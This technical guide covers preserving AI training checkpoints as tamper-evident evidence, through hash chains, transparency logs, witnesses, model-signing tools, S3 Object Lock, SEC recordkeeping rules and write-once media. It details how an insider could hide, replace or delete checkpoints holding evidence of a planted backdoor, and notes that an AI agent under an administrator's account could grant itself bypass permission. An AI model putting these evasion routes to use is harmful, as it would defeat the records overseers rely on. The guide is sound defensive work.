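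Publishing a record also helps protect it from tampering, because nobody can recall every copy of a newspaper. A company called Surety has run the 1991 scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), which shows photographs of the current hash printed in the *New York Times*. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the scheme relies on certain hash values staying available, so someone has to keep at least one copy of the newspaper.

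Routine hashing works best against people who learn only later that they have something to hide. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that handles many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company time-stamped every document on creation, it would be too late to alter the incriminating ones by the time anyone knew which they were. It would likewise be too late for an executive who discovers in March that a checkpoint from the previous June is embarrassing. But an engineer who planted a backdoor in June knew from the start what he would need to fake and could do it before the first hash.

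A time stamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, so nobody back-dated it, but the file could be much older. Haber and Stornetta note that a time stamp can also rule out an older file if time-stamping is part of creating the document. A developer could apply their idea by using the custodian's receipt for checkpoint 120 to set the order of the training data for the next stretch. Nobody could then have trained the genuine checkpoint 121 before the custodian issued that receipt, because the checkpoint's weights depend on it. An auditor would have to replay that stretch of training to confirm that the developer had used the receipt to order the data.

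#### When a hash function ages

Cryptographers sometimes find ways to make two files with the same hash, so an archive may last longer than its original hash function stays secure. Once a function is broken, every time stamp based on it becomes doubtful. Haber and Stornetta propose stamping the old certificates again with a new function before the old one breaks. The archive should also rehash the checkpoints, since an old root no longer identifies one file if somebody can build another to match. Rehashing requires reading all 2.8 PB, which takes about six and a half days at 5 GB per second.

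Checkpoints are easier to forge than text once a hash function weakens. Forged text has to make sense, which rules out most of the files with a matching hash. The last digits of a model's weights look random, so a forger could vary them while searching for a match and hardly affect how the model behaves.

### Logs that can prove they only grow

Anyone who wants to check a chain must receive every link, but this hardly matters for one training run, because the custodian can hold the hashes of every save. Crosby and Wallach agree that chains suit low volumes and cases where every auditor already receives every event.

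A log shared by many runs or developers is different. Crosby and Wallach tested a log with 80 million entries. A chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen entry was in the log, while their tree-based log needed about 3 KB. They assume the log's operator is dishonest and require the operator to answer two kinds of challenge.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. It works like the proof for block 9,000, except that the leaves are records of whole checkpoints.

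A consistency proof shows that the log has only been added to since an earlier date. Suppose a custodian holds the log's root from when it had 120 entries, and the operator now presents a root for 200. The operator sends a small set of hashes from the current tree. The custodian uses them to compute the new root and recomputes the old one by treating everything after entry 120 as empty. If both match, the first 120 entries are unchanged. For a log of 200 entries, the proof needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

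These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can falsify the entries beneath it without risk. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each root they receive to an auditor immediately, and they assume at least one auditor is honest.

In their design, the hashes in a section of the tree never change once the section is full, so the operator can write the log to write-once storage in order. Clients can also flag entries, and the tree carries the flags up to the root. If the training system flags the record of every checkpoint the archive must keep, a custodian can request the list of flagged records and verify that it is complete, even in a log that mostly records discarded saves.

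### Witnesses

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs and show each to a different audience. The custodian might see the real record of checkpoint 120 while a regulator sees the doctored one. Each log is internally consistent, so neither audience notices anything wrong. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that people cannot detect such a split view unless someone other than the operator tells them what others have seen.

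A witness is an independent party that signs the state of a log after checking it. The operator sends it a log head, which consists of the log's name, number of entries and root. (Engineers who build these logs also call a log head a checkpoint, but it is unrelated to training checkpoints.) The witness asks for a consistency proof against the last head it signed, and signs the new one only if the proof holds. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, the witness also signs the time and attests that this is the largest consistent version it has seen. A reader can refuse any log head that has too few of these signatures.

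According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but preventing split views takes a quorum of $N$ signatures from a fixed list of $M$ witnesses. If two conflicting log heads both reach the quorum, at least $2N - M$ witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness will not do. With 15 witnesses, one dishonest witness could be enough to allow a split view if the quorum is 8, but it would take at least seven if the quorum is 11.

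Witnesses can run other quick checks. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) suggests that they reject entries whose timestamp is far off or whose sequence number does not increase, and that they publish what they sign. For a training run, they could also check that the step numbers follow the developer's saving schedule. Witnesses do not judge whether an entry is true, so they would still sign a log containing the hash of a forged checkpoint.

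Everyone who relies on the log should agree on the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a public-log project, points out that if two parties trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. Publicly logging model signatures makes such split views easier to discover, but ruling them out depends on independent parties comparing what they see. Google's claim that public logging makes split views impossible is therefore subject to the same precaution. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that newer logs offer stronger protection than Certificate Transparency, the older system for website certificates from which they derive.

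Working witness networks exist, though they are young. Transparency.dev reports 15 dedicated devices held by trusted custodians, but one team operates the whole network, so it counts as a single source of trust. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another witness, a test version whose operators warn users to expect bugs. Both could help a developer test the method, but neither yet provides a dependable set of independent witnesses.

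A public log might disclose how often a developer saves checkpoints, and some developers will not want to reveal even that. Mih (2026), in a draft submitted for internet standardisation but not yet a standard, describes a log that stays with its operator. An outside witness receives only the log's signed states, checks that they are consistent, and keeps or countersigns them. This design would suit a training run well.

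### Tools for signing models

Several tools already hash and sign AI models. Their designers mostly had finished models in mind, so a developer would have to adapt the tools to checkpoints.

| Tool | What it signs | Overhead | What its signatures depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model signing 1.0 | A list of hashes of the model's files | No figure given | A secure login, or a secret key |
| Atlas | Hashes of inputs and outputs, with a record of how one became the other | Under 8% of training time in small tests | Secure hardware and an honest log operator |
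| AIBoMGen | Hashes of the data, settings, software environment and resulting model | 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job | One key held by the training platform |
| AICert | The inputs and final weights of a fine-tuning run | No figure given | A security chip in the server |

**Model signing** is the option closest to ready for use. Google released version 1.0 of the library in 2025 with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It signs a whole folder of files at once, which suits a checkpoint made of thousands of shards. CoSAI recommends the format and suggests hashing extremely large files in portions, much like the 1 GB blocks above. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue this way since March 2025. By default the library uses Sigstore, a public signing service that ties each signature to a person's or program's login,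 so there is no long-lived key to steal. But an insider with a valid login can still sign a doctored file.

In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) go further by recording what happens during training. Their system runs the training code inside a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner should not be able to inspect or alter, and the hardware generates the signing key there. They measured the overhead while fine-tuning two small models and call the results preliminary. An eight percent overhead would add more than four days to the 54-day Llama 3 run, but a figure from such small jobs may not carry over. Large runs need support for graphics processors and for training across many machines, and both are unfinished. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware, which an insider with access to the machine room could attempt.

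*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) relies on trusting the training platform instead of special hardware. Users submit data and settings but cannot run their own code, and the platform hashes everything and signs the result. Hashing and signing took about as long for 13-second jobs as for jobs of nearly four minutes, so their share of the total time fell from about 3% to under 0.2%. These were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and hashing 14 TB would take far longer. No frontier developer could work within a fixed menu of training methods, but the separation of roles is worth copying, so that the person who trains the model does not control the program that fingerprints it.

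The Future of Life Institute built AICert, a prototype, with the start-up Mithril Security. AICert uses a chip found in most servers to record which software ran and bind a training job's inputs to the resulting weights. It covers only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it when it was released in 2024.

All four depend on keeping something safe. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole their platform's key could undermine its guarantees. They suggest storing keys in a hardware security module, which signs on request without revealing the key. This protects against copying, but an administrator allowed to send requests to the module can still have it sign a forgery.

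A stolen developer key endangers only records that the custodian has not yet received. Haber and Stornetta observe that their chain fixes the order of events without any signatures. A thief who steals the key in December can sign a fake checkpoint 120, but the custodian has held a different root for that checkpoint since June.

### What fingerprints cannot do

Fingerprints do not prevent deletion. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest operator from destroying records in its own custody, and rely on extra copies to address that problem. Preventing the loss of a checkpoint requires a retention lock or a copy that the administrator cannot reach.

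Fingerprints also don't show that a file came from the training run the developer describes. Google's guarantee for signed models holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, and Vandendriessche and colleagues say that poisoned data in a valid format would pass their checks. If an engineer alters the weights in memory before the first hash, the altered weights will get a valid record.

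An auditor cannot verify a checkpoint by retraining the model and comparing hashes, because training is not normally deterministic. But recording the hashes early forces a dishonest developer to commit to specific checkpoints before it knows what investigators will ask. If a later replay of training casts doubt on checkpoint 120, the developer cannot produce a better version and claim to have had it all along.

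## Specifying a retention lock

A retention lock is meant to protect checkpoints from deletion, which fingerprints cannot do. Vendors use words such as "immutable" for locks of very different strength, including some that an administrator can switch off in seconds. A developer should therefore write down exactly what the lock must do before choosing a product.

### The fields of a lock

A complete specification has seven fields. The right-hand column fills them in for checkpoint 120 of the running example.

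| Field | What it settles | Setting for checkpoint 120 |
|---|---|---|
| What is locked | Which files, and which version of each | Every file needed for a replay |
| Start | When the countdown begins | When the developer withdraws the last model trained from this checkpoint |
| Length | How long the lock lasts after that | 5 years, and in any case until 31 December 2036 |
| Who may extend it | Who can move the end date later | The archive team and one person outside it |
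| Who may release it | Who can start the countdown, and who can end the lock early | Two named people can start the countdown. Nobody can end the lock early |
| Clock | Whose time decides that the date has come | A clock that no administrator of the archive can set |
| Expiry | What happens when the lock ends | The files stay until someone approves their deletion |

It is easy to leave part of a checkpoint unlocked. If each of the 2,000 training machines writes one file per checkpoint, the 200 checkpoints consist of 400,000 files, and each file may need its own lock. An insider who finds one unlocked file can delete it and make that checkpoint useless for a replay.

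Extending a lock is much less dangerous than shortening one, so more people can have permission to do it. There should still be a limit on how long a lock can last. Otherwise, someone who holds a grudge or mistypes a year could lock 2.8 PB until 2126 and leave the developer paying for the storage.

The clock matters most on storage that the developer runs itself. If an administrator can set the system's clock forward to 2037, every lock that ends in 2036 may expire at once. In a public cloud, the provider runs the clock, so the developer's staff cannot change it.

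Many storage systems have cleanup rules that delete old files automatically. If one applies to the archive, it could delete checkpoint 120 the day after its lock ends, without anyone having decided to delete it. The specification should state that the lock's expiry only makes deletion possible.

### Governance mode and compliance mode in Amazon S3

Amazon S3, a cloud storage service, has a write-once feature called Object Lock, described in the Amazon Web Services (AWS) manual *Locking objects with Object Lock*. S3 stores files in containers called buckets, and Object Lock requires a bucket that keeps old versions. When someone uploads a file under an existing name, the earlier file stays in the bucket as an older version. Each lock protects one version of one file.

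Every retention period has one of two modes. In **governance mode**, most users cannot delete a locked file or change its lock, but anyone with the `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` permission can. The request must also include an explicit override, but Amazon's web console adds it by default, so this requirement does not stop an administrator with the permission from accidentally deleting a locked file there.

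In **compliance mode**, no user can delete the file before its end date, shorten the period, or change the mode. This applies even to the root user, who has full control of the account. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the whole AWS account.

Governance mode gives little protection against a storage administrator. The developer could give nobody the bypass permission, but an administrator who manages permissions can usually grant it to himself. So can anyone who steals his password, or an AI agent that works under his account. Compliance mode stops all of them, at least inside S3.

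In compliance mode, a mistake can't be undone until the lock ends. If an engineer locks training data that a court later orders the developer to erase, the developer can't delete it until then. Files that may need to be deleted should therefore stay out of the locked bucket. AWS suggests trying retention settings in governance mode first, which a developer can do with a small test file before locking any checkpoints in compliance mode.

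### Why a legal hold is not enough

A legal hold is weaker against an insider than a retention period that ends in 2036, even though the hold has no end date. In S3, anyone with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission can place or remove a legal hold. If checkpoint 120 had no other protection, an administrator could remove the hold and immediately delete the files.

Legal holds and retention periods work independently. If a file has both, it stays locked until the retention period has ended and someone has removed the hold. AWS recommends legal holds when nobody knows how long a file must be kept, such as during an external audit with no fixed end date.

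If an investigation is still open a month before checkpoint 120's lock ends, a legal hold would keep the files as long as everyone with permission to remove the hold is honest. An investigator who suspects an insider should extend the retention date instead, because in compliance mode nobody can undo the extension. If the investigation might take much longer, the investigator can extend the date six months at a time.

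| Protection on checkpoint 120 | What an insider needs in order to delete it today |
|---|---|
| None | Permission to delete files |
| Legal hold only | Permission to change legal holds, and permission to delete |
| Governance mode | The bypass permission, and permission to delete |
| Compliance mode | Control of the whole account, in order to delete it |
| Compliance mode and a legal hold | The same. The hold matters only after the retention date |

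### Hiding or replacing a file without breaking its lock

If a request to delete a locked file specifies a version, S3 returns an error. If the request gives only the file's name, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, which becomes the current version. The locked version is still in the bucket, but it no longer appears in an ordinary listing.

A cleanup script could therefore seem to delete checkpoints 90 to 110 while removing nothing. An auditor who looks only at current files might then conclude that those checkpoints never arrived. Unless someone corrects that mistake, nobody will extend the locks, and the insider can permanently delete the checkpoints once the locks expire.

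Replacement works in a similar way. An insider with upload permission can store a doctored file under a genuine file's name. S3 saves it as a new version and returns that version to anyone who requests the file by name. The genuine version remains stored and locked.

The lock cannot prevent either trick, but good records make both harmless. When the archive stores a checkpoint, it should record the version ID that S3 assigns to each file and send the list to the custodian who holds the checkpoint's root hash. An investigator can then request each file by its version ID and check its hash. The archive should also raise an alarm whenever a delete marker or a second version appears, since an archive of finished checkpoints should contain neither.

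#### Default locks

A bucket can apply a default lock to every new file, so nobody has to remember to set one. However, a lock set on an individual file overrides the default. An engineer who controls the upload could give checkpoint 120 a one-day lock and delete it two days later.

The developer can prevent this with a bucket policy, a set of access rules attached to the bucket. The policy can set a minimum and a maximum retention period. Anyone who can edit the policy can lift these limits for later uploads, but cannot shorten compliance-mode locks already in place. A program outside the storage team's control should therefore check the lock on every new file and report any lock that is missing or too short.

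The faulty copies that the archive keeps for investigation need a lock too. Each takes up 14 TB, or 0.5% of the archive. That is a small amount of storage to give up to keep new files protected while staff check them.

### Working out when the lock ends

With **fixed retention**, the developer chooses the lock's end date when storing the file. Anyone with the `s3:PutObjectRetention` permission can postpone that date. For an archive of 400,000 files, the developer can use a batch tool that extends the lock on every file in a list, as described in AWS's product overview *Amazon S3 Object Lock*. A file missing from the list keeps its old end date. If staff forget to run the extension, the whole archive becomes deletable when the locks expire.

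**Variable retention** is safer in this respect because the lock continues if nobody acts. The developer switches on an event hold, which lasts until someone releases it, and sets a duration that begins at the release. AWS gives account closure and the end of a contract as examples of suitable events. For a checkpoint, a good choice is the withdrawal of the last model trained from it, since someone may discover a problem at any time while the model is in use.

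The developer can also set a minimum date. If $M$ is the minimum date, $R$ the date on which someone releases the hold, and $D$ the duration, then

$$\text{end date} = \max(M,\; R + D).$$

Suppose the archive stores checkpoint 120 on 1 June 2027 in compliance mode, with an active event hold, a duration of 5 years and a minimum date of 31 December 2036.

| Someone releases the hold on | Release date plus 5 years | The lock ends on |
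|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2029 | 1 June 2034 | 31 December 2036 (the minimum date) |
| 31 December 2031 | 31 December 2036 | 31 December 2036 |
| 1 January 2033 | 1 January 2038 | 1 January 2038 |
| Never | Always 5 years away | No date |

The minimum date determines when the files can be deleted if the hold is released before the end of 2031, and the duration determines it for later releases. Each protects against a different kind of dishonest release. Suppose an insider releases the hold the day after the archive stores the checkpoint, falsely claiming that the developer has withdrawn the model. He could delete the files in June 2032 if there were no minimum date, but the minimum date makes him wait until the end of 2036.

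If the model is still in use in 2040, the minimum date has passed and no longer helps. An insider who releases the hold in 2040 still has to wait until 2045 for the lock to expire. Others have those five years to notice, and anyone with permission can extend the lock during that time.

An insider might also try to shorten the duration. Suppose the hold is still on at the start of 2033, so the end date is currently 1 January 2038, and an administrator cuts the duration from five years to one day. S3 never moves an end date earlier, so the files remain locked until 1 January 2038. But if someone releases the hold in March 2038, the lock will end the next day instead of in March 2043. The archive should treat a shortened duration as seriously as a released hold.

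AWS lists seven permissions for Object Lock operations but doesn't say which one allows a user to release an event hold. The developer should test this, because staff who are only supposed to extend locks might also be able to release them.

### Locks on other systems

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud make a similar distinction in their retention locks. An administrator can set a changeable retention policy and later lock it, after which the retention period can be extended but not shortened. Evidence that a bucket "has a retention policy" therefore proves little unless it also shows that the policy is locked. Both services also offer holds with no fixed end, which have the same weakness as S3 legal holds if one insider can remove them.

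Some on-premises storage appliances offer dual authorisation, where one administrator requests a sensitive change and a second person, often a security officer, has to approve it. This is stronger than S3's governance mode because one stolen password is not enough to make the change, and more forgiving than S3's compliance mode because two people together can correct a mistake.

The protection that dual authorisation adds depends on who the two people are. If both report to the same executive, that executive can tell both to approve. If the storage administrator can create accounts, he may be able to approve his own request under another name. Dual authorisation works best for actions that a lock has to leave open, such as releasing an event hold or editing a bucket policy. It is safer to have no procedure for deleting a locked checkpoint early.

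### What American securities law requires

Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the most developed legal specification of a write-once archive. It applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, and a parallel rule covers some dealers in swaps. It does not apply to AI developers, but it is a useful model because the SEC wrote it for firms that may want to get rid of their own records and has revised it several times as storage technology changed.

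#### 1997: write-once storage

The SEC (1997) allowed firms to keep their records electronically if the storage preserved them "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". The original proposal was about optical disks, on which a laser burns a permanent pattern, but the final rule allowed any technology that met this standard.

Firms also had to keep a duplicate of each record in a separate place and log who entered or changed records. The SEC had proposed logging every access but dropped the requirement for people who could only read. A checkpoint archive should log reads as well, because of the risk of theft.

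Two further conditions were meant to let the SEC read the records even if the firm had closed, refused to help investigators or indexed its disks badly. At least one third party had to be able to download the records and promise to do so for regulators if the firm did not. The firm also had to keep up-to-date instructions for reading its files, or deposit them with an escrow agent. A developer could also put its checkpoint-loading software in escrow.

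#### 2003: locks made of software

Optical disks were inconvenient for large archives, and vendors began to sell magnetic disks with built-in controls that blocked changes. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted these systems after vendors told the commission that nobody could turn the controls off. It also confirmed that the lock could end when the legal retention period did.

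The commission rejected systems that only reduce the risk of deletion, such as those using passwords or approval policies. It also ruled out relying on fingerprints, since they don't preserve the original. Governance mode looks inadequate by this test because a user with the right permission can still delete the record. AWS points customers with regulated records towards compliance mode.

The same document advises that senior managers should approve how a firm configures its retention periods. A record that arrives without a retention period should get a permanent one by default, so that a missing setting leads to keeping too much. The system must also be able to hold records beyond their normal period, for instance after a subpoena. All three practices suit checkpoints, but if the archive is meant to guard against executives, someone else needs to check the settings they approve.

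In 2019 the SEC went a step further and accepted locks that consist of software alone.

#### 2022: the audit-trail alternative

SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gave firms a second option, which took effect in January 2023. Instead of preventing changes, a firm may use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail for as long as the record has to be kept. The trail must show:

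- every modification and deletion of the record
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it
- the identity of the individual responsible, if applicable
- whatever else is needed to establish that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

An ordinary activity log is not enough to meet the re-creation requirement. An entry such as "administrator deleted checkpoint 120 at 14:05" would not satisfy the rule unless the system could still produce checkpoint 120.

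A person's identity is required only "if applicable" because a commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. This leaves a gap for a checkpoint archive, where an AI agent may delete files. The archive's audit trail should identify the agent and the person or program that started it.

The 2022 amendment also loosened the third-party condition. A firm may now have one of its own executives, instead of an outsider, promise to hand over records. The executive must be able to obtain the records, either directly or through a specialist on his staff. This is cheaper, but it gives no protection if the executive is the one who wants a record destroyed, so a checkpoint archive should follow the 1997 version.

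The rule may change again. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the SEC's agenda for October 2026 includes a proposal to clarify or remove the test of whether a record relates to a firm's "business as such". The SEC has used that phrase since 1997 to decide which emails firms must keep. Proskauer, a law firm, also describes the proposal as concerning the scope of the rule. A lock can't protect messages that a firm never archives because it wrongly decided they didn't count as business. Choosing checkpoints by step number avoids that kind of judgement.

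### Write-once storage or an audit trail?

Broker-dealers had a good case for the audit trail. Their working systems change with every transaction, while a write-once archive holds snapshots that are hard to search. LPL Financial told the SEC that its write-once system was expensive to build and maintain and had no use except compliance. Fidelity wrote that examiners usually ask for data from the working systems anyway.

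The SEC agreed that its staff rarely ask for the write-once copy unless they suspect that someone has altered a record. That is unusual for a broker-dealer, but an archive meant to reveal tampering exists mainly for such cases.

Trade associations wanted to go further and replace write-once storage with a general duty to have appropriate systems and controls, as the American commodities regulator had done. The SEC refused because such a duty has no specific, testable result. With write-once storage or an audit trail, an examiner can ask for the original record and check whether the firm produces it. The same test works on a vendor who claims to have "robust controls".

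The SEC designed the audit trail to protect records as well as write-once storage does. Whether it succeeds depends on who controls the trail and the stored originals, and under the rule the firm largely decides how to protect them.

| | Write-once storage | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when an insider deletes checkpoint 120 | The system refuses | The working copy goes, but the system keeps the original and records the deletion |
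| What he must do to get rid of it completely | Defeat the lock, wait for it to end, or destroy the storage beneath it | Delete the preserved original. To hide this, he must also alter or stop the trail |
| Who is best placed to do so | Someone who controls the lock software, the hardware or the account | An administrator of the system that keeps the trail and the originals |
| Main advantage | Fewer people have to be honest | Staff can work with live records and see who changed what |
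| Main weakness | Mistakes stay until the lock ends | Protection is only as good as the separation between the trail and its administrators |

Write-once storage is a better choice for checkpoints than the audit trail. The strongest argument for the audit trail is that working records keep changing, which doesn't apply to finished checkpoints. The SEC suggests that write-once storage may suit emails, which are also complete once sent.

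An audit trail would not save much storage either. To be able to re-create a deleted 14 TB checkpoint, the system has to keep all 14 TB, whereas the old version of a corrected ledger line takes only a few bytes. The developer would then still need a lock to stop an administrator from deleting the preserved copy.

A retention lock is still needed when a custodian holds hashes of the checkpoints. If a checkpoint contains the only evidence of a backdoor, an insider may delete both it and its preserved original, even though the hashes would prove the deletion.

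Audit trails are more useful for the parts of the archive that change, such as its index, its permissions, its bucket policy and the state of each event hold. A lock on a checkpoint does not record who uploaded the file or who tried to delete it. The SEC therefore requires firms that choose write-once storage to keep a separate audit record of what they put into it, and it allows them to use a lock for some records and an audit trail for others. A developer can likewise lock the checkpoints and keep an audit trail for the parts that change. It should regularly send the trail's latest hash to the custodian.

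### A checklist for judging a lock

Vendors often cite outside assessments of their products. AWS, for example, says that the consultancy Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under the SEC's rule. Such an assessment is useful, but it covers what the product can do, and a customer can still choose governance mode or leave files unlocked. The developer should therefore also test its own settings. It can do this with small files in a separate bucket, if that bucket has the same configuration and administrators.

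| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Can anyone delete a locked file early? | Try it from the most powerful account, naming the exact version. The request should fail |
| Can anyone shorten the lock or weaken its mode? | Try both from the same account |
| Is every file in the checkpoint locked? | Compare the files and their end dates with the list that the archive sent to the custodian |
| Can an uploader choose a shorter lock? | Upload a file with a one-day lock. The system should reject it |
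| Does hiding or replacing a file go unnoticed? | Delete one test file by name and upload a new version of another. An alarm should reach someone outside the storage team, and both originals should still be readable |
| Who can release an event hold, and how much warning does that give? | Try a release from each role, and check the end date that results |
| Can an administrator move the clock? | On the developer's own hardware, set the clock forward on a test system and see whether locks expire |
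| Will anyone know that a lock is about to end? | Check that a reminder goes to at least two people in different departments, a year ahead |
| Does anything delete files at expiry? | Let the lock on a test file run out, and see whether the file is still there a week later |
| Who can edit the log of all this? | Look for each of these tests in the log, then try to remove an entry as the storage administrator |
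| What could destroy the files without touching the lock? | List everyone who can close the account, destroy the disks or delete the decryption keys |

Someone who does not administer the storage should run the tests before the first checkpoint arrives, and again after any change to permissions or software. A developer that finds a weakness before storing any checkpoints can create a new bucket. Once the archive is full, fixing one would mean copying 2.8 PB to a new bucket and paying for the old bucket until its locks expire.

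## Write-once media and offline vaults

A retention lock is software that protects a checkpoint only while it works and the underlying disks survive. In case either fails, a developer can keep another copy offline, on a medium that enforces the write-once rule in some other way. These are separate precautions, because a write-once disc in a connected drive is still online, and anyone who opens a safe can rewrite an ordinary hard disk stored inside.

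### What stops a rewrite

A laser burns data into a write-once optical disc in a pattern that no drive command can reverse. *Content Immutable Storage* (Hsu, Huang and Ong, 2004), a report from IBM's research division, reports that firms traditionally kept trustworthy electronic records on such discs. An insider could burn extra marks over a recorded track, but that would spoil the data without producing a convincing fake. It would be much easier to record a doctored copy on a blank disc and substitute it for the original.

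High-capacity optical discs are also hard to buy. *The Reverse File System* (Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador) reports that Sony launched a 5 TB disc in 2020 and discontinued it in 2024. A developer who had chosen it would have needed three discs per checkpoint, or 600 in all, and would now depend on a stock of old drives.

Glass and ceramic media work on the same principle. Microsoft's system uses a laser to make tiny marks inside a glass plate, and one from the start-up Cerabyte uses a laser to cut holes in a thin ceramic layer. Both materials should outlast tape, but an insider could swap a plate as easily as a disc. A buyer should also ask who will be able to supply a device to read the plates in 2036.

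Write-once tape relies on the drive to prevent overwriting. The usual standard is LTO (Linear Tape-Open), whose cartridges hold ordinary magnetic tape. WORM (write once, read many) cartridges leave the factory with a distinct format that the drive's firmware recognises, according to Starline's vendor page *Perform with WORM*. The drive then will not overwrite anything. A person who could install altered firmware might get around this, though few people have the skill. The patent application *Method And Apparatus For Tamper-proof Wirte-once-read-many Computer Storage* (Sion, 2010) points out that tape systems rely on everyone using approved drives. A cruder attack is to use a strong magnet, which erases both the data and the guide tracks that the drive needs, leaving the cartridge plainly unusable.

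Vendors also build write-once systems from ordinary hard disks. Hsu and colleagues consider the software in these systems too weak against insiders. Sion describes an earlier invention that permanently disables writing by blowing a fuse in the disk drive. But an insider can copy altered data onto an identical drive and install that one instead. Disks fail often enough that administrators replace them routinely, so a swap would attract little attention.

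Another approach is to put a small computer between the disk and the machine that writes to it. The small computer accepts new data but gives that machine no command for erasing stored data. The protection still depends on trusting whoever can open the small computer's case or holds its administrator key.

| Medium | What stops a rewrite | Who could still defeat it | How that would show |
|---|---|---|---|
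| Optical disc, glass or ceramic | A permanent physical change | Anyone who can swap or destroy the item | The substitute has the wrong hash, or the item is missing |
| WORM tape | Firmware in the drive | Someone with altered firmware, a strong magnet or a substitute cartridge | Wrong hash, or a tape that will not load |
| Hard disks with a software lock | Software on the storage system | An administrator who can open the machine | Possibly only through a hash held elsewhere |
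| Append-only device | A separate computer | Someone who opens the device or has its administrator key | Broken authentication codes, if the device keeps them. An authorised deletion may leave no sign |

All of these media are open to substitution, which a custodian's copy of the root hash would expose.

### Hiding a record without changing it

In *Fossilization*, another IBM report, Hsu and Ong (2004) write that WORM storage "by itself effectively offers no value as far as trust is concerned". They argue that an archive must protect the stored record, the means of finding it, and its delivery to the person who asked for it.

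Protecting a stored record includes protecting the data that records how its pieces fit together. Suppose a record has four blocks on write-once storage, but the list of blocks is on an ordinary disk. An insider can write a new third block and edit the list to point to it without touching the original blocks. A checkpoint made of 2,000 shards has the same weakness if the file that maps shards to parts of the model is rewritable.

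An insider can also hide a record by editing the index. The computer scientist Marianne Winslett warned that indexes for write-once disk systems sat on ordinary storage and called altering one "a piece of cake", according to iTnews' *US security expert reveals WORM compromise*. In a tape vault, the index is the catalogue that records that checkpoint 120 is on cartridge 88. If someone removes that line, the cartridge stays intact, but an investigator may never ask for it.

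Hsu and Ong want the index kept on write-once storage too, arranged so that adding a record cannot affect how anyone finds earlier ones. A simple way to do this in a vault with a few hundred cartridges is to write the whole catalogue so far onto every new cartridge. To remove checkpoint 120 from the record, an insider would then have to replace all the later cartridges too.

Software between the storage and the investigator can change a record before it arrives. Hsu and Ong give the example of a patch that filters out selected records. Someone could similarly modify a checkpoint-loading program to replace suspicious weights with clean ones. Investigators should therefore hash the bytes on their own machine and load them with software they obtained independently.

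Two of the report's assumptions suit business records better than checkpoints. Hsu and Ong generally assume that a record is genuine when it is created, but an engineer planting a backdoor may forge a checkpoint from the start. They also worry less about wholesale destruction because it would be obvious and make the owner look guilty, but that would not deter a ransomware gang. They recommend physical security and remote mirroring against deliberate destruction, but a mirror that repeats deletions would not help, whereas an offline copy would.

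Researchers also disagree somewhat about how to build a write-once device. Hsu and Ong prefer custom hardware or firmware, so that few people know enough to attack it. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues criticize some commercial WORM drives as closed designs that buyers cannot examine, and they publish their own software. A developer worried about foreign intelligence services has good reason to prefer a design it can inspect, because those services could learn a manufacturer's secrets or recruit its staff.

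### Three research designs

Researchers have built or proposed several devices that protect records even after an attacker controls the computer writing them.

| Design | Attacker it assumes | What it leaves possible | Relevant speed | Time for one 14 TB checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong WORM | An insider with administrator rights and physical access | Destroying the disks | 21 to 24 MB/s for hashing inside its secure processor | About a week |
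| HardLog | A remote attacker who takes over the operating system | Physical attacks, and deletion by the administrator | About 240 MB/s | 16 hours |
| Reverse File System | An attacker who controls the host computer, or one who attacks the device itself | False new entries, stopping the log, and damage to the device | 4.2 to 63.5 MB/s | 2.6 to 39 days |

Of the three, only **Strong WORM** is designed for an insider who has both the administrator's password and physical access to the hardware. Sion adds a tamper-resistant processor to an ordinary storage server. If someone tries to break into the processor, it destroys its internal state, including its keys.

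When the server stores a record, the processor assigns the next serial number and signs both the record's attributes, such as its retention period, and a hash of its contents. The server keeps the data and signatures on normal disks. If an insider alters the contents or the retention period, the signatures no longer match.

Deletion is harder to hide than in an ordinary archive because the serial numbers have no gaps. If a reader asks for record 120 and the server cannot produce it, the server must either show a deletion certificate, which the processor signs only after the retention period ends, or use signed limits to show that 120 is in a range of expired numbers or has not been assigned yet. The processor re-signs the highest serial number every few minutes, so the server cannot use an old signed value to deny that recent records exist.

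Sion also handles legal holds more strictly than Amazon S3 does. Only an outside authority can place one, using its own signature, and only that authority can release it. The processor keeps its own clock inside the sealed enclosure, where no administrator can change it.

Strong WORM guarantees only that nobody can alter or remove a record undetected, although the title of its patent application calls the system "tamper-proof". Someone can still physically destroy the disks, so it needs a second copy as much as any other design does.

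Sion gives a sustained rate of 450 to 500 new records per second. The rate rises to 2,000 to 2,500 in bursts of at most one to three hours, when the processor uses weaker signatures that it replaces later. Both rates are upper limits that exclude the time spent writing to disk. The abstracts of *Strong WORM* (2008) and *Fighting mallory the insider* (2012) both claim more than 2,500 transactions per second, which is close to the burst rate and about five times the sustained rate.

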